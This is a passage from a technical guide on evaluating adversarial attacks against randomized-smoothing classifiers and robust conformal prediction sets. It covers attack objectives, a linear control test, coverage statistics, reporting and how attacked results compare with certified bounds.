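The attack must use the same norm, radius and pixel scale as the certificate. Many networks standardise their input by dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before this step so that their radii refer to the original pixel values. An attack that applies a limit of 0.25 after standardisation moves the original image by only about 0.05.

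The evaluator also has to decide whether to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, as attack code often does to produce a valid image. The half-space bound covers every point in the ball, including those with impossible pixel values, so removing this restriction tests the theorem more strongly. Keeping it is more realistic if the system accepts only ordinary image files. The inequality between the guarantee and the attack result holds either way.

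### Scoring the attack on fresh noise

An attacker who tries many perturbations and keeps the one that looks best will overestimate its effect. If the true label holds 55% of the vote at each of 100 candidate points, and the attacker estimates each share from 128 noise samples, the lowest estimate will typically be about 44%.

The error can be larger for RCP1, which adds noise only once to each input. Suppose its prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the true label at each point the attack visits. An evaluator who checks the set once at each of 20 steps and stops at the first miss has a 64% chance of finding one. Counting these misses as successful attacks would give a coverage of 36%, when the true coverage is 95%.

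The evaluator should therefore use three separate batches of noise. The attack uses one to compute gradients and another to choose between steps and restarts. Once the perturbation is fixed, the evaluator runs the complete system on the third batch and records the result, whether or not the attack succeeds. Repeating this last stage until the system fails would bring back the same error.

The evaluator can get a firmer result on a single image by running the certification procedure at the attacked point, as Dimitrov and colleagues did. If the procedure returns the wrong label with a positive radius, the evaluator can conclude with at least 99.9% confidence that the smoothed classifier misclassifies that point.

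The number of samples the defended system uses also affects the score. Salman and colleagues, who count an abstention as an error, found that accuracy under attack rises when the system uses more noise samples, because it abstains less often. An evaluator could therefore make an attack look stronger just by giving the system fewer samples. The test should use as many samples as the deployed system will, and the evaluator should report abstentions separately from wrong labels.

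### Removing the true label from a prediction set

To change a classifier's correct prediction, an attacker must make another label score higher than the true one, so the attack has to consider at least two labels. Removing the true label from a prediction set only requires pushing that label's score below the threshold. Since the threshold is already fixed when the attacker chooses the perturbation, the best attack minimizes the true label's smoothed score.

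For RSCP and CAS with the softmax score, the smoothed score is the average of F_y over the noise. Minimising this average is the SmoothAdv problem, so the attack needs no changes. Because the objective doesn't involve the threshold, an evaluator can attack each image once and reuse the result for coverage targets of 85%, 90% and 95%.

Recent coverage tests still use SmoothAdv. In their 2025 paper on RCP1, Zargarbashi and colleagues ran it against RCP1 and BinCP, and used ordinary PGD against sets without smoothing. They found SmoothAdv stronger than PGD against smoothed scores. The 2026 tests of proxy certificates used a similar attack. Dimitrov and colleagues' box centres are an alternative, but without a direct comparison we don't know which attack is stronger. For BinCP, RCP1 and the adaptive score, changing the objective is the more obvious improvement.

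**BinCP.** An attack on the average score can waste effort against the method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski by lowering scores on noisy copies that are far above the threshold τ. Suppose τ = 0.30 and the prediction set keeps labels that score at least τ on at least 40.3% of the copies. If the true label scores 0.90 on 30% of the copies and 0.35 on the other 70%, its average is 0.515.

Lowering the scores of 0.90 to 0.40 reduces the average to 0.365, but the label stays in the set because every copy still reaches τ. Lowering the scores of 0.35 to 0.29 instead removes the label, because only 30% of the copies then reach τ, even though the average falls only to 0.473.

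Like a vote share, this share has no useful gradient. The attacker can replace the count with a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 around τ, such as the sigmoid

1/(1 + exp(−(s − τ)/T)),

where s is the true label's score on a noisy copy and the temperature T, a separate quantity from the number of steps, controls how gradual the rise is. The attack then minimises the average of this function over the copies. With T = 0.05, a copy that scores 0.35 has about 30,000 times as much influence on the gradient, per unit of score, as one that scores 0.90.

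If T is too small, the gradient almost vanishes when all the copies are far from the threshold. The attacker can start with a large T and reduce it during the search. The final test must use the real count, because a low value of the smooth substitute doesn't prove that the label has left the set.

**RCP1.** The same substitute works here, with the public threshold q in place of τ. Because the attacker can't know the noise in advance, the attack should minimise the chance of reaching q over many noise samples, which takes far more computation than the defence.

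Zargarbashi and colleagues say only that they use the attack from Salman and colleagues, which lowers the average softmax probability. BinCP and RCP1 both depend on how often the score reaches a threshold, so an attack that targets this frequency might reduce their coverage more than the one tested.

An ordinary gradient can point in the wrong direction when the attack targets the adaptive score, 1 − [ρ + u·π_y]. The term ρ covers only the labels ranked above y, so if the true label y ranks first, ρ is zero and stays zero under a very small change to the image. A small step can then lower the score only by increasing π_y, which makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

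Suppose the true label ranks first with probability 0.6. Its score, averaged over the random number u, is 0.70. Following the gradient towards a probability of 1 would lower the score to 0.50 at best. If the attacker instead raises a rival label to 0.50 and lowers the true label to 0.45, the score falls to 0.275. The gradient does not reflect this drop, because ρ jumps when the two labels change places.

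A sigmoid solves this problem too. The attack can add to ρ a fraction of a rival's probability that grows smoothly as that probability rises relative to π_y, instead of adding all of it only when it exceeds π_y. This provides a gradient for bringing the rival closer to the true label even before it overtakes. A simpler option is to minimise the average softmax probability and measure the resulting adaptive score. An evaluator can run both attacks and choose between their results on separate noise. Either attack should average over both u and the image noise, since the attacker knows neither in advance.

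### Enlarging the set

An attacker can also make a prediction set useless by adding wrong labels, without removing the true one. A set of all ten CIFAR-10 classes satisfies any coverage guarantee. If a system sends images with large prediction sets to a human reviewer, an attacker could overload the reviewer without reducing coverage.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPSA, an attack designed to increase set size. Set size is the number of labels that reach the threshold, so it has the same gradient problem as BinCP's count. OPSA replaces the yes-or-no threshold decision for each label with a sigmoid and adds the results over all labels.

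Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the coverage target and therefore doesn't know the threshold either. OPSA uses the true label's own score on the attacked image as a substitute. Its objective is

Σ_k 1/(1 + exp(−(f_k − f_y)/T)),

where f_k is the network's score for label k, f_y is its score for the true label, and T is again a temperature. The term for the true label is always one half. The other terms give a smooth count of the rivals that score higher than the true label, so OPSA in effect pushes the true label down the ranking.

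Whether this enlarges the sets depends on how the defender calibrates. Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration images and the test images, so the two remained exchangeable and coverage stayed near 90%. The attack lowered the true labels' scores, which lowered the threshold and let more labels pass it. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a method that trains on adversarial images, the average set size rose from 1.51 labels on clean images to 4.02 under OPSA.

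Ordinary PGD with 40 steps raised it to 3.97. On networks trained with three other standard methods of adversarial training, OPSA beat PGD by only 0.03 to 0.22 labels. Small differences are to be expected, because in this set-up any attack that lowers the true labels' scores also lowers the threshold. On the network that Bao and colleagues trained to resist OPSA, PGD produced slightly larger sets than OPSA.

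These experiments used networks without smoothing and an ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness levels, so they don't measure how far an attacker could enlarge a certified set. The certified methods in this comparison usually calibrate on clean images, so an attack cannot change their threshold. With the threshold fixed, pushing the true label down the ranking would mainly reduce coverage and might make the sets smaller.

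To enlarge a set with a fixed threshold, the attacker should put the actual threshold into the sigmoid. For RSCP, this means maximising

Σ_k 1/(1 + exp(−(s̄_k − q′)/T)),

where s̄_k is the smoothed score of label k and q′ is the lowered threshold, which the attacker may know. This attack concentrates on labels just below the threshold and gains nothing from moving the true label.

The half-space bound limits how much such an attack can raise a label's smoothed score. In the earlier example, RSCP lowered its threshold from 0.30 to 0.153. Applying the bound once more gives 0.064. No attack with r/σ = 0.5 can bring a label with a clean smoothed score below 0.064 up to the threshold, so an evaluator can count the labels with clean scores of at least 0.064 to get an upper limit on the set size under attack, apart from sampling error. With softmax scores, the smoothed scores of all labels add up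 to 1, so at most six labels can reach 0.153.

Attacks on coverage and attacks on set size need separate runs, because a single attack would give misleading results for at least one of the two. A perturbation that adds wrong labels to the prediction set may also raise the true label's score, and one that removes the true label may also shrink the set.

### A control test with a known answer

An attack on a smoothed classifier may fail because the classifier is robust, the search is poor or the code contains a mistake. An evaluator can check for the last two by first running the attack on a classifier for which the correct result is known.

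A linear classifier with two labels is suitable because the half-space bound is exact for it. The base classifier returns label A if w·x + b ≥ 0 and label B otherwise, where w is a vector of length 1 and b is an offset. If b is chosen so that the test image lies 0.5 inside the region for A, and σ = 0.5, the probability that a noisy copy gets label A is Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1) = 0.841.

The worst perturbation of length 0.25 moves the image straight towards the boundary and halves the distance to it. The probability of label A falls to Φ(0.25/0.5) = Φ(0.5) = 0.691, which equals the half-space bound. PGD needs a gradient, so the attack can replace the classifier's yes-or-no votes with a sigmoid of w·x + b as the probability for A. The evaluator should score the result with the real votes and not clip the noisy pixel values, since clipping would change these probabilities.

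With 100,000 fresh noise samples, the measured share should be within about 0.003 of 0.691. If the attack stops at a higher value, it is too weak. A result of 0.726 means that it moved the image by only 0.2, when 0.25 is allowed. A result near 0.816 would be consistent with mistakenly applying the limit after standardising the pixels, which moves the image by only 0.05.

A result clearly below 0.691 means the test has an error, since no perturbation within the ball can reduce the share that far. The projection may allow too large a perturbation, the noise may have the wrong standard deviation, or the evaluator may have scored the attack on the same noise used for the search. A share of 0.5 would suggest that the perturbation is twice as long as allowed.

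The same classifier can test attacks on prediction sets if w·x + b is the conformity score. If a label's score reaches the threshold on 60% of the noisy copies, a correct attack on BinCP should reduce this share to 40.3%. For RCP1, a correct attack should reduce a probability of 96.3% to 90%.

Ordinary PGD on the base classifier also passes this control, as does SmoothAdv with a single noise sample, because the gradient of a linear function points in the same direction everywhere. To make the test harder, the evaluator can add a fine ripple to w·x + b that runs at right angles to w, with a height of 0.01 and a maximum slope of 20.

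The ripple moves the boundary by no more than 0.01, so the lowest possible share for label A remains between 0.684 and 0.699. But at most points the base classifier's gradient now points almost sideways, so PGD on the base classifier will waste most of its steps. Averaging over noisy copies largely cancels the sideways part. An attack that reaches about 0.69 on both versions can follow the smoothed classifier, although a real network may still have peaks the attack misses.

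## Measuring coverage and set size

After the attack perturbs each test image, the evaluator measures set size and empirical coverage, which is the share of test images whose prediction set contains the true label. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call empirical coverage a "sanity check" because a theorem already guarantees the true coverage. The check is useful only if the evaluator knows how much empirical coverage can vary by chance.

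### The protocol

1. **Hold out data.** Collect a pool of labelled images that played no part in training the network or in choosing settings such as the noise level.
2. **Split.** Divide the pool at random into a calibration set and a test set.
3. **Calibrate.** Compute the threshold from the clean calibration images.
4. **Attack.** Search for a damaging perturbation of each test image within the stated radius.
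5. **Build the sets.** Run the complete system on the clean and attacked versions of each test image, with noise that the attack has not used.
6. **Record.** For each version, note whether the set contains the true label and how many labels it has. Keep the image's class as well.
7. **Repeat.** Return to step 2 with a new random split.

A network usually gives higher scores to the true labels of its training images than to those of new images. Calibrating on training images would therefore set the threshold too high, and the prediction sets would miss too many true labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same point about proxy certificates, noting that once the network is fixed, its training images are not exchangeable with new ones.

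The test images must also be separate from the calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 100th-lowest calibration score, so 901 of those images score at or above it if no scores tie. Clean coverage measured on the calibration images would therefore be 90.1% for any network.

Repeating the split takes little compute if the evaluator scores every image once and then splits the stored scores, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends. This also works for attacks that only lower the average score, but an attack aimed at the threshold of BinCP or RCP1 has to run again for each split.

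An evaluator who stores scores reuses the same noise in every split. This matters most for RCP1, whose sets depend on a single noisy copy of each image. To vary the noise, the evaluator can store scores for several noisy copies of each image and use a different copy in each split.

### How far coverage can vary by chance

The first source of variation is the calibration set. By chance, it can give a threshold that is too high, which lowers coverage on new images.

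For ordinary prediction sets on clean data, the size of this effect does not depend on the network. Replace each score by the share of all possible images whose true labels score lower. If no scores tie, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The miss rate is the share belonging to the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of n such numbers. It therefore follows a Beta distribution, and so does the coverage:

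coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k), with standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

As before, k is α(n + 1) rounded down. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 calibration images and 3 points for 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent images from one source, tied scores can only raise coverage relative to this distribution.

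The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. True coverage is below 85% for about 5.5% of calibration sets of 100 images, but almost never for sets of 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction* considers about 1,000 images enough for most purposes.

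Published tests differ widely in this respect. The last column gives the standard deviation for ordinary sets with a 90% target, in percentage points:

| Method tested | Calibration images | Splits | Variation from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.4 |
| RSCP, ImageNet | 25,000 | 50 | 0.2 |
| CAS | 100 to 150 | 100 | 2.4 to 3.0 |
| BinCP | 100 to 250 | 100 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
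| RCP1, CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | about 205 | 100 | 2.1 |

Gendler and colleagues divided the held-out images equally between calibration and testing. The later papers used small calibration sets, which Zargarbashi and colleagues describe as a setting with few labels. Small sets show how a method works when labels are scarce, but a single run gives little evidence about coverage.

The second source of variation is the test set. For a fixed threshold, the number of covered test images follows a binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. With 1,000 test images and 90% coverage, the standard deviation from this source is 0.9 points. Together, the two sources give a beta-binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023)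 explains that the binomial distribution alone is not enough because all test images share one threshold, so their results are not independent.

Suppose an evaluator measures 88.5% coverage under attack on one split, with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images. This is 1.5 points, or 1.1 standard deviations, below the 90% target. A method with exactly 90% coverage would do this badly about 14% of the time, so the result does not refute the guarantee. Using the binomial distribution alone would understate that chance, putting it at about 6%. Coverage below about 86.7% would be a stronger reason for doubt, since it would occur by chance in only about one split in a hundred.

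The calculation is for clean data, but it also applies to attacks on RSCP, CAS and BinCP. Under attack, these methods should have coverage at least as high as the clean coverage of the uncorrected sets.

RCP1's coverage under attack can vary more between calibration sets than the coverage of ordinary sets. In the running example, with r = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and 200 calibration images, it varies by about 2.8 points in the worst case allowed by the half-space bound, compared with 2.1 for ordinary sets. RCP1 calibrates at 96.3%, where clean coverage varies by only 1.3 points, but the attack roughly doubles differences between calibration sets.

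### Testing one fixed threshold

An operator who has calibrated a system needs to know the coverage of the threshold in use, not the average over calibration sets. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends freezing the threshold and testing it on a separate audit set. The count of covered images is then binomial, so the evaluator can compute an exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the coverage. If 885 of 1,000 audit images are covered, the 95% interval runs from about 86.4% to 90.4%.

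Zwart's paper is about clean data with two classes, but the binomial argument also works for attacked images if the evaluator attacks each one separately using the same procedure. The interval then describes coverage against that attack. The evaluator must choose the settings and quantities before the audit, as with the threshold of a proxy certificate.

If the result is low, the operator can recalibrate with more images or choose a stricter target.

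### Why repeated splits are not independent

If every trial used new images, averaging over 100 trials would cut the standard deviation from 1.3 points to 0.13. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the formula for this reduction, but notes that with real data an evaluator can only re-split the same images. In the RSCP experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, two random test sets of 5,000 images share about 2,500.

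For ordinary sets on clean data, the average coverage over all possible splits of one pool is exactly 1 − k/(n + 1), apart from ties, because the rank argument applies to random splits of any collection of images. This holds even if the network was trained on the whole pool. A clean average close to 90% therefore shows that the calibration code works, but not that the pool represents the images the system will receive.

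The same argument predicts the clean coverage of RCP1, which is ordinary conformal prediction on noisy images with a stricter target. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and drew 10% of them for calibration in each run. For σ = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation of coverage over runs should be:

| Radius | Predicted coverage | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92.2% ± 2.0 | 92.1% ± 2.0 |
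| 0.12 | 93.7% ± 1.8 | 93.7% ± 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 96.6% ± 1.3 | 96.6% ± 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 99.0% ± 0.7 | 99.0% ± 0.7 |

The agreement is good evidence that the experiment applied the stricter target correctly, despite the error in the paper's pseudocode. It doesn't support any claim about robustness, because the prediction uses no information about the network or the attack.

The ImageNet figures fit less well. The paper describes 50,000 images for the ResNet network, which would give 5,000 for calibration and a standard deviation of about 0.3 points at a radius of 0.25, but the reported value is 0.7. At a radius of 1, the sets contained all 1,000 labels, although about 1,900 calibration images should be enough to give a threshold at that radius. Both results suggest that the calibration sets had closer to 1,000 images.

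Coverage under attack depends on the pool of images. If the pool contains unusually many images that are easy to attack, every split draws on them and the average stays too low. Adding more splits reduces only the variation from how the pool is divided. As a rough guide, an average of 89% over many splits of a pool of 2,000 images still has an error of about 0.7 points, the binomial error for 2,000 images. The exact error depends on how closely an image's clean and attacked scores are related.

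An evaluator can choose one split before the experiment and use it for the statistical test. The other splits show how much coverage and set size depend on the calibration set.

### Why average set size misleads

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue in the RCP1 paper that a method with a smaller average set size can be less useful. In their example, which uses a dataset with 1,000 classes, one method might return a single label for half the images and all 1,000 labels for the rest, an average of about 500. Another might return 100 labels for every image. They consider the second method less useful because a list of 100 labels rarely helps anyone decide.

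However, the first method's single labels may be wrong more often than its overall coverage suggests. The full sets always contain the true label, so if overall coverage is 90%, one image in ten gets a single, wrong label, and the single labels are right only 80% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report both the share of small sets and their coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues checked this for RCP1 on ImageNet and found that the small sets had coverage above the target.

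Their ImageNet results with ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5 show how much the average leaves out:

| Radius | Average size | At most 1 label | At most 5 labels | At most 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 13.9% | 43.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 8.2% | 28.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 3.6% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 11.5% |

At a radius of 0.50, the sets contain 98 labels on average, but a quarter of them have ten or fewer. If a person could check up to ten labels, the system would still be useful for those images.

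"At most one label" includes empty sets, which reduce the average size but always miss the true label, so the evaluator should count them separately from sets with exactly one label. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that empty sets are common only when the target coverage is lower than it needs to be.

The share of single-label sets is a good measure if a system can act only on a definite answer. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a score designed to increase this share. In the paper's experiments, the score often cut the share of sets without exactly one label substantially, for example by 20%, while increasing the average set size only slightly. So the method with the smallest average set size doesn't necessarily produce the most single-label sets.

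The share of prediction sets that contain every label shows how often the method gives the user no information. On CIFAR-10, Gendler and colleagues ran RSCP with a network trained without noise, and the sets met the coverage target but contained nine of the ten labels on average.

Set size also varies from one calibration set to another. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) measures this by averaging size over test images and then computing the variance over calibration sets. In the running example, RCP1's sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.74 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.53 over runs, so an operator with one calibration set could easily get an average of 3.2 or 4.3. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.75, the standard deviation was 89 labels.

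Average set sizes from different papers are hard to compare if the networks differ. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* says such comparisons are usually impossible unless the network can be reproduced exactly. To compare two methods, an evaluator should run both on the same network and images, with the same coverage target.

### Coverage by class

Gendler and colleagues measured coverage separately for each CIFAR-10 class under attack. With the softmax score, the sets were about the same size for every class, but coverage varied greatly and tended to fall below the target for birds, cats, deer and dogs. With the adaptive score, coverage varied less because the sets were larger for the difficult classes.

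*A Gentle Introduction* suggests reporting the lowest coverage of any group. The groups can be classes or ranges of set size, such as one label, two labels and more than two. Each group has fewer images than the whole test set, so its measured coverage varies more. With 100 test images in each of ten classes, the standard deviation per class is about 3 points. Even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest measured value would typically be about 85%.

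The problem is worse on ImageNet. With 25 test images in each of 1,000 classes, the lowest measured coverage would probably be below 70% by chance alone. An evaluator can combine related classes, such as all breeds of dog, but should choose the groups before looking at the results.

Low coverage in one class does not refute a marginal guarantee, but it matters to anyone who uses the system mainly for that class. An attacker can also target the classes with the lowest coverage.

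### Clean and attacked results side by side

The most informative comparison measures corrected and uncorrected sets on both versions of the same test images:

| Sets | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Should be close to the target | Shows how much damage the attack does |
| Corrected | Shows the cost when nobody attacks | Tests the guarantee |

Gendler and colleagues included all four cases. On clean images, the uncorrected sets reached 90% coverage and RSCP's sets exceeded it. RSCP's sets were about as large on clean images as on attacked ones. The protection therefore enlarges the sets on every image, and most images in ordinary use are likely to be clean.

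Some excess coverage on clean images is unavoidable, as with RCP1's 96.6% coverage in the running example. Coverage of 99% would suggest a loose bound or an unnecessarily large allowance for sampling error. Higher coverage requires larger prediction sets, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note in the CAS paper.

On attacked images, coverage far above the target can also mean that the attack is too weak.

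Using the same images to measure clean and attacked coverage also reduces the error in the difference between them. Suppose the attack removes the true label from 60 of 1,000 sets and adds it to 5. Coverage falls by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points for that threshold. Using separate groups of 1,000 images would give a standard error of about 1.4 points.

### Reporting checklist

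- The origin of the images, and confirmation that neither training nor tuning used them.
- The numbers of calibration images, test images and splits, and whether the splits reuse one pool.
- The target coverage, radius, noise level and number of noise samples, with a reference to the attack settings.
- Clean and attacked coverage for corrected and uncorrected sets, with the result for one split chosen in advance.
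- The standard deviation over splits, labelled as such, and a separate estimate of the error from the limited pool.
- The distribution of set sizes, including the shares of empty, single-label and full sets.
- The coverage of the small sets, and the share of all images that get a single wrong label.
- Coverage and set size for each class or group, with the number of test images in each.

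## Comparing attacked results with the guaranteed bound

In nearly every published test, the result under attack is better than the guaranteed bound. The difference can come from a conservative proof, from the sampling used to compute the certificate, or from an attack that missed the worst perturbation.

### Ordinary, smoothed and corrected sets

Gendler and colleagues attacked three kinds of prediction set at a 90% target: ordinary sets, smoothed sets with no correction for an attacker, and RSCP's corrected sets. The radius was 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet, and the noise level was twice the radius. They used PGD against the ordinary sets and SmoothAdv against the smoothed ones. With the softmax score, average coverage over 50 splits was:

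| Dataset | Ordinary sets | Uncorrected smoothed sets | Corrected smoothed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.27% | 86.78% | slightly above 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.24% | 87.10% | slightly above 90% |
| ImageNet | 38.02% | 88.12% | slightly above 90% |

The networks' accuracy partly explains the low coverage of ordinary sets. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 89.94% of clean images correctly, so a set with 90% coverage needs little more than the top label. Under attack, the network's accuracy was 26.7%, almost the same as the sets' coverage under attack. Accuracy fell even lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, to 12.19% and 19.59%, but the larger sets there contained the true label more often.

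Coverage can also fall below accuracy. A VGG-19 network classified 93.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 54.96% and its coverage to about 30%. When a network is more accurate than the coverage target, the threshold excludes some labels that the network ranks first. An attack can then remove the true label from the set without changing the classification, so accuracy under attack is a poor substitute for measuring coverage.

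The uncorrected smoothed sets missed the target by 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points. This gap is too large to be due to chance, because the limited number of images adds an error of only about 0.3 points on the CIFAR datasets and less on ImageNet.

### A lower limit for uncorrected sets

The theory behind RSCP also limits how far an attack can reduce the coverage of uncorrected smoothed sets. On RSCP's Φ⁻¹ scale, an attacker can lower a score by at most r/σ, which was 0.5 in these tests, so a true label can drop out of the set only if its clean score is less than 0.5 above the threshold. For example, if the threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.30, every true label with a clean average of at least 0.49 stays in the set. The lower limit on coverage is essentially the share of calibration images whose true labels score at least 0.5 above the threshold on the Φ⁻¹ scale.

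This limit depends on the calibration scores, so nobody chooses it in advance. A share of about 85% estimated from the 5,000 CIFAR-10 calibration images has a standard error of half a percentage point.

Gendler and colleagues plotted the limit next to the measured coverage, and the limit was slightly lower on all three datasets. They suggested that a better attack on the smoothed score might narrow the gap. The limit may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that an attacker can lower every score near the threshold by the full 0.5. This would require the network to behave like the worst-case half-space around each of those images.

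### Coverage as the radius grows

A test at one radius does not show how quickly protection fails. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski plotted coverage against the attack radius on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 for the smoothed sets. The coverage of ordinary sets fell to nearly zero at a very small radius, while the coverage of uncorrected smoothed sets declined much more slowly with both the softmax and adaptive scores.

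Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the test for BinCP and RCP1 at σ = 0.5, with SmoothAdv as the attack on the smoothed sets. The corrected sets of both methods withstood the attack, and the uncorrected sets again kept far more coverage than ordinary sets.

For RCP1, they also compared the measured coverage of uncorrected sets with the theoretical minimum, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this minimum is:

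| Radius | Guaranteed coverage of uncorrected RCP1 sets |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 87.7% |
| 0.12 | 85.1% |
| 0.25 | 78.3% |
| 0.50 | 61.1% |
| 0.75 | 41.4% |
| 1.00 | 23.6% |

The measured coverage stayed above the guaranteed minimum. Zargarbashi and colleagues call their guarantee "very conservative" because it uses no information about the distribution of scores or inputs. This plausibly explains the gap, but an attack aimed at RCP1's threshold might also narrow it.

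Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP, which uses a neural network verifier, at a radius of only 0.02. Its prediction sets covered well over 90% of true labels under attack, but ordinary sets lost only a little coverage at that radius, so the attack was too mild to test the correction severely. VRCP draws no noise samples, so its excess coverage must come from loose verifier bounds, a weak attack or both.

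### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

When Salman and colleagues used more noise samples in SmoothAdv, accuracy under attack moved closer to certified accuracy. Part of the gap was therefore due to a weak attack, and a different objective or more restarts might narrow it further.

Gendler and colleagues provide further figures from the same attack. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained at five noise levels, with an attack radius of 0.125. They classified one noisy copy of each image instead of taking a vote, so the argument behind RCP1 also applies to accuracy. If average accuracy over images and noise is a, no attack within the radius can lower it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ). The last column gives this minimum:

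| σ | r/σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 2 | 87.13% | 68.96% | 19.3% |
| 0.125 | 1 | 81.69% | 67.84% | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 75.19% | 65.18% | 57.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 63.84% | 57.34% | 54.1% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 47.99% | 44.41% | 43.0% |

At σ = 1, the attack lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and the bound allows at most 5.0, so even a perfect attack could do little more. At σ = 0.0625, the attack lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the bound allows up to 68. The bound is of little use there, though a stronger attack might still find many more errors. Ranking the networks by accuracy under this attack alone would put the one trained with σ = 0.0625 first, even though it has the weakest guarantee.

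Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their bound is in a different way, by searching for adversarial examples beyond the certified radius R of ImageNet images. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. If the classifier were linear and the vote shares known exactly, every image would have an adversarial example just beyond R.

The attack's many failures do not prove that the true radii are much larger, because it maximised the average loss, a weaker objective than SmoothAdv's. The number of noise samples also caps the certified radius, so for an image with a unanimous vote, the radius computed from the exact vote share might be well beyond 1.5R.

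### Three causes of a gap

If both figures concern the same system, perturbations and definition of an error, a gap between them has three possible causes. An evaluator can investigate each by changing one part of the experiment:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound does not use the model's structure | Use a bound with more information about the same model | Network, noise level and attack | The guarantee improves |
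| The certificate uses too few noise samples | Certify with more samples | Network, type of bound and attack | The guarantee improves |
| The attack is weak | Use a better objective, more steps or more restarts | Network and certificate | The result under attack gets worse |

The number of noise samples is the easiest to check. The evaluator certifies each image with, say, 100,000 samples, then repeats the calculation using only the first 1,000. Sharing samples removes most of the random variation from the comparison. The number of samples the deployed system uses for its predictions has to stay the same, because changing it would also change accuracy under attack.

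The model's structure is harder to study because the half-space bound covers every possible base classifier with the same smoothed value. The evaluator can start with information already available. The minimum accuracies in the table above use only the average over all images, so they are calculated for the worst case, in which every image has the same chance of a correct answer.

To find out how far a real network is from this case, the evaluator can estimate each image's probability of a correct answer from many noise samples, apply the half-space bound to each estimate, and average the results. Using a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for each probability keeps sampling errors from inflating the average.

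Another such check is to compare the set sizes of CAS and RSCP without sampling corrections. The difference measures how much of RSCP's conservatism comes from not using the distribution of noisy scores.

If a gap remains after these changes, the bound may not account for some other feature of the network, or the attack may still miss the worst point. A linear control test can rule out some coding errors, but finding the worst point may be much harder on a real network.

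Suppose certified accuracy is 60% and accuracy under attack is 80%. Using more noise samples raises certified accuracy to 66%, and a stronger attack lowers accuracy under attack to 74%. Sampling and the original attack then account for six percentage points each of the original 20-point gap. The remaining eight points are unexplained, and completing these two checks is not enough to attribute them to the bound.

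For prediction sets, the guarantee is fixed at the target coverage, so a loose bound or a large sampling correction makes the sets larger and raises their coverage under attack above the target. Improving the bound or adding samples should therefore produce smaller sets with coverage closer to the 90% target.

### The network-intrusion study

In July 2026, Zhenpeng Li reported a large gap between attacked results and the guaranteed bound in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. Li smoothed language models that classify network traffic records as normal or as one of several kinds of intrusion. He added noise with σ = 0.25 only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 such features, and HIKARI-2021 has 25.

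The certificates used 200 noise samples per record. Li ran PGD on a separate XGBoost decision-tree model and gave the resulting perturbations to the smoothed classifier, which took a majority vote over 20 noisy copies. Robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy by 17 to 32 percentage points, including 30 points in one HIKARI test. Li concluded that using only 200 samples made the certificate conservative and that more samples would narrow the gap.

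Before testing this explanation, we have to put the figures on the same basis. Robustness under attack was a share of the records classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy was a share of all records. The certified figures match those of the smoothed Qwen3-8B classifier on CIC and the smoothed LLaMA3-8B classifier on HIKARI, which were correct on 79% and 88% of clean records. Multiplying robustness under attack by these percentages gives the approximate accuracy under attack over all records. At an attack budget of 0.05, this conversion alone reduces the gap from 24 to about 5 points on CIC and from 17 to about 5 on HIKARI.

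The norms also differ. The attack could change every feature by up to ε, but the certificate limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. If all d features change by ε, the length is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

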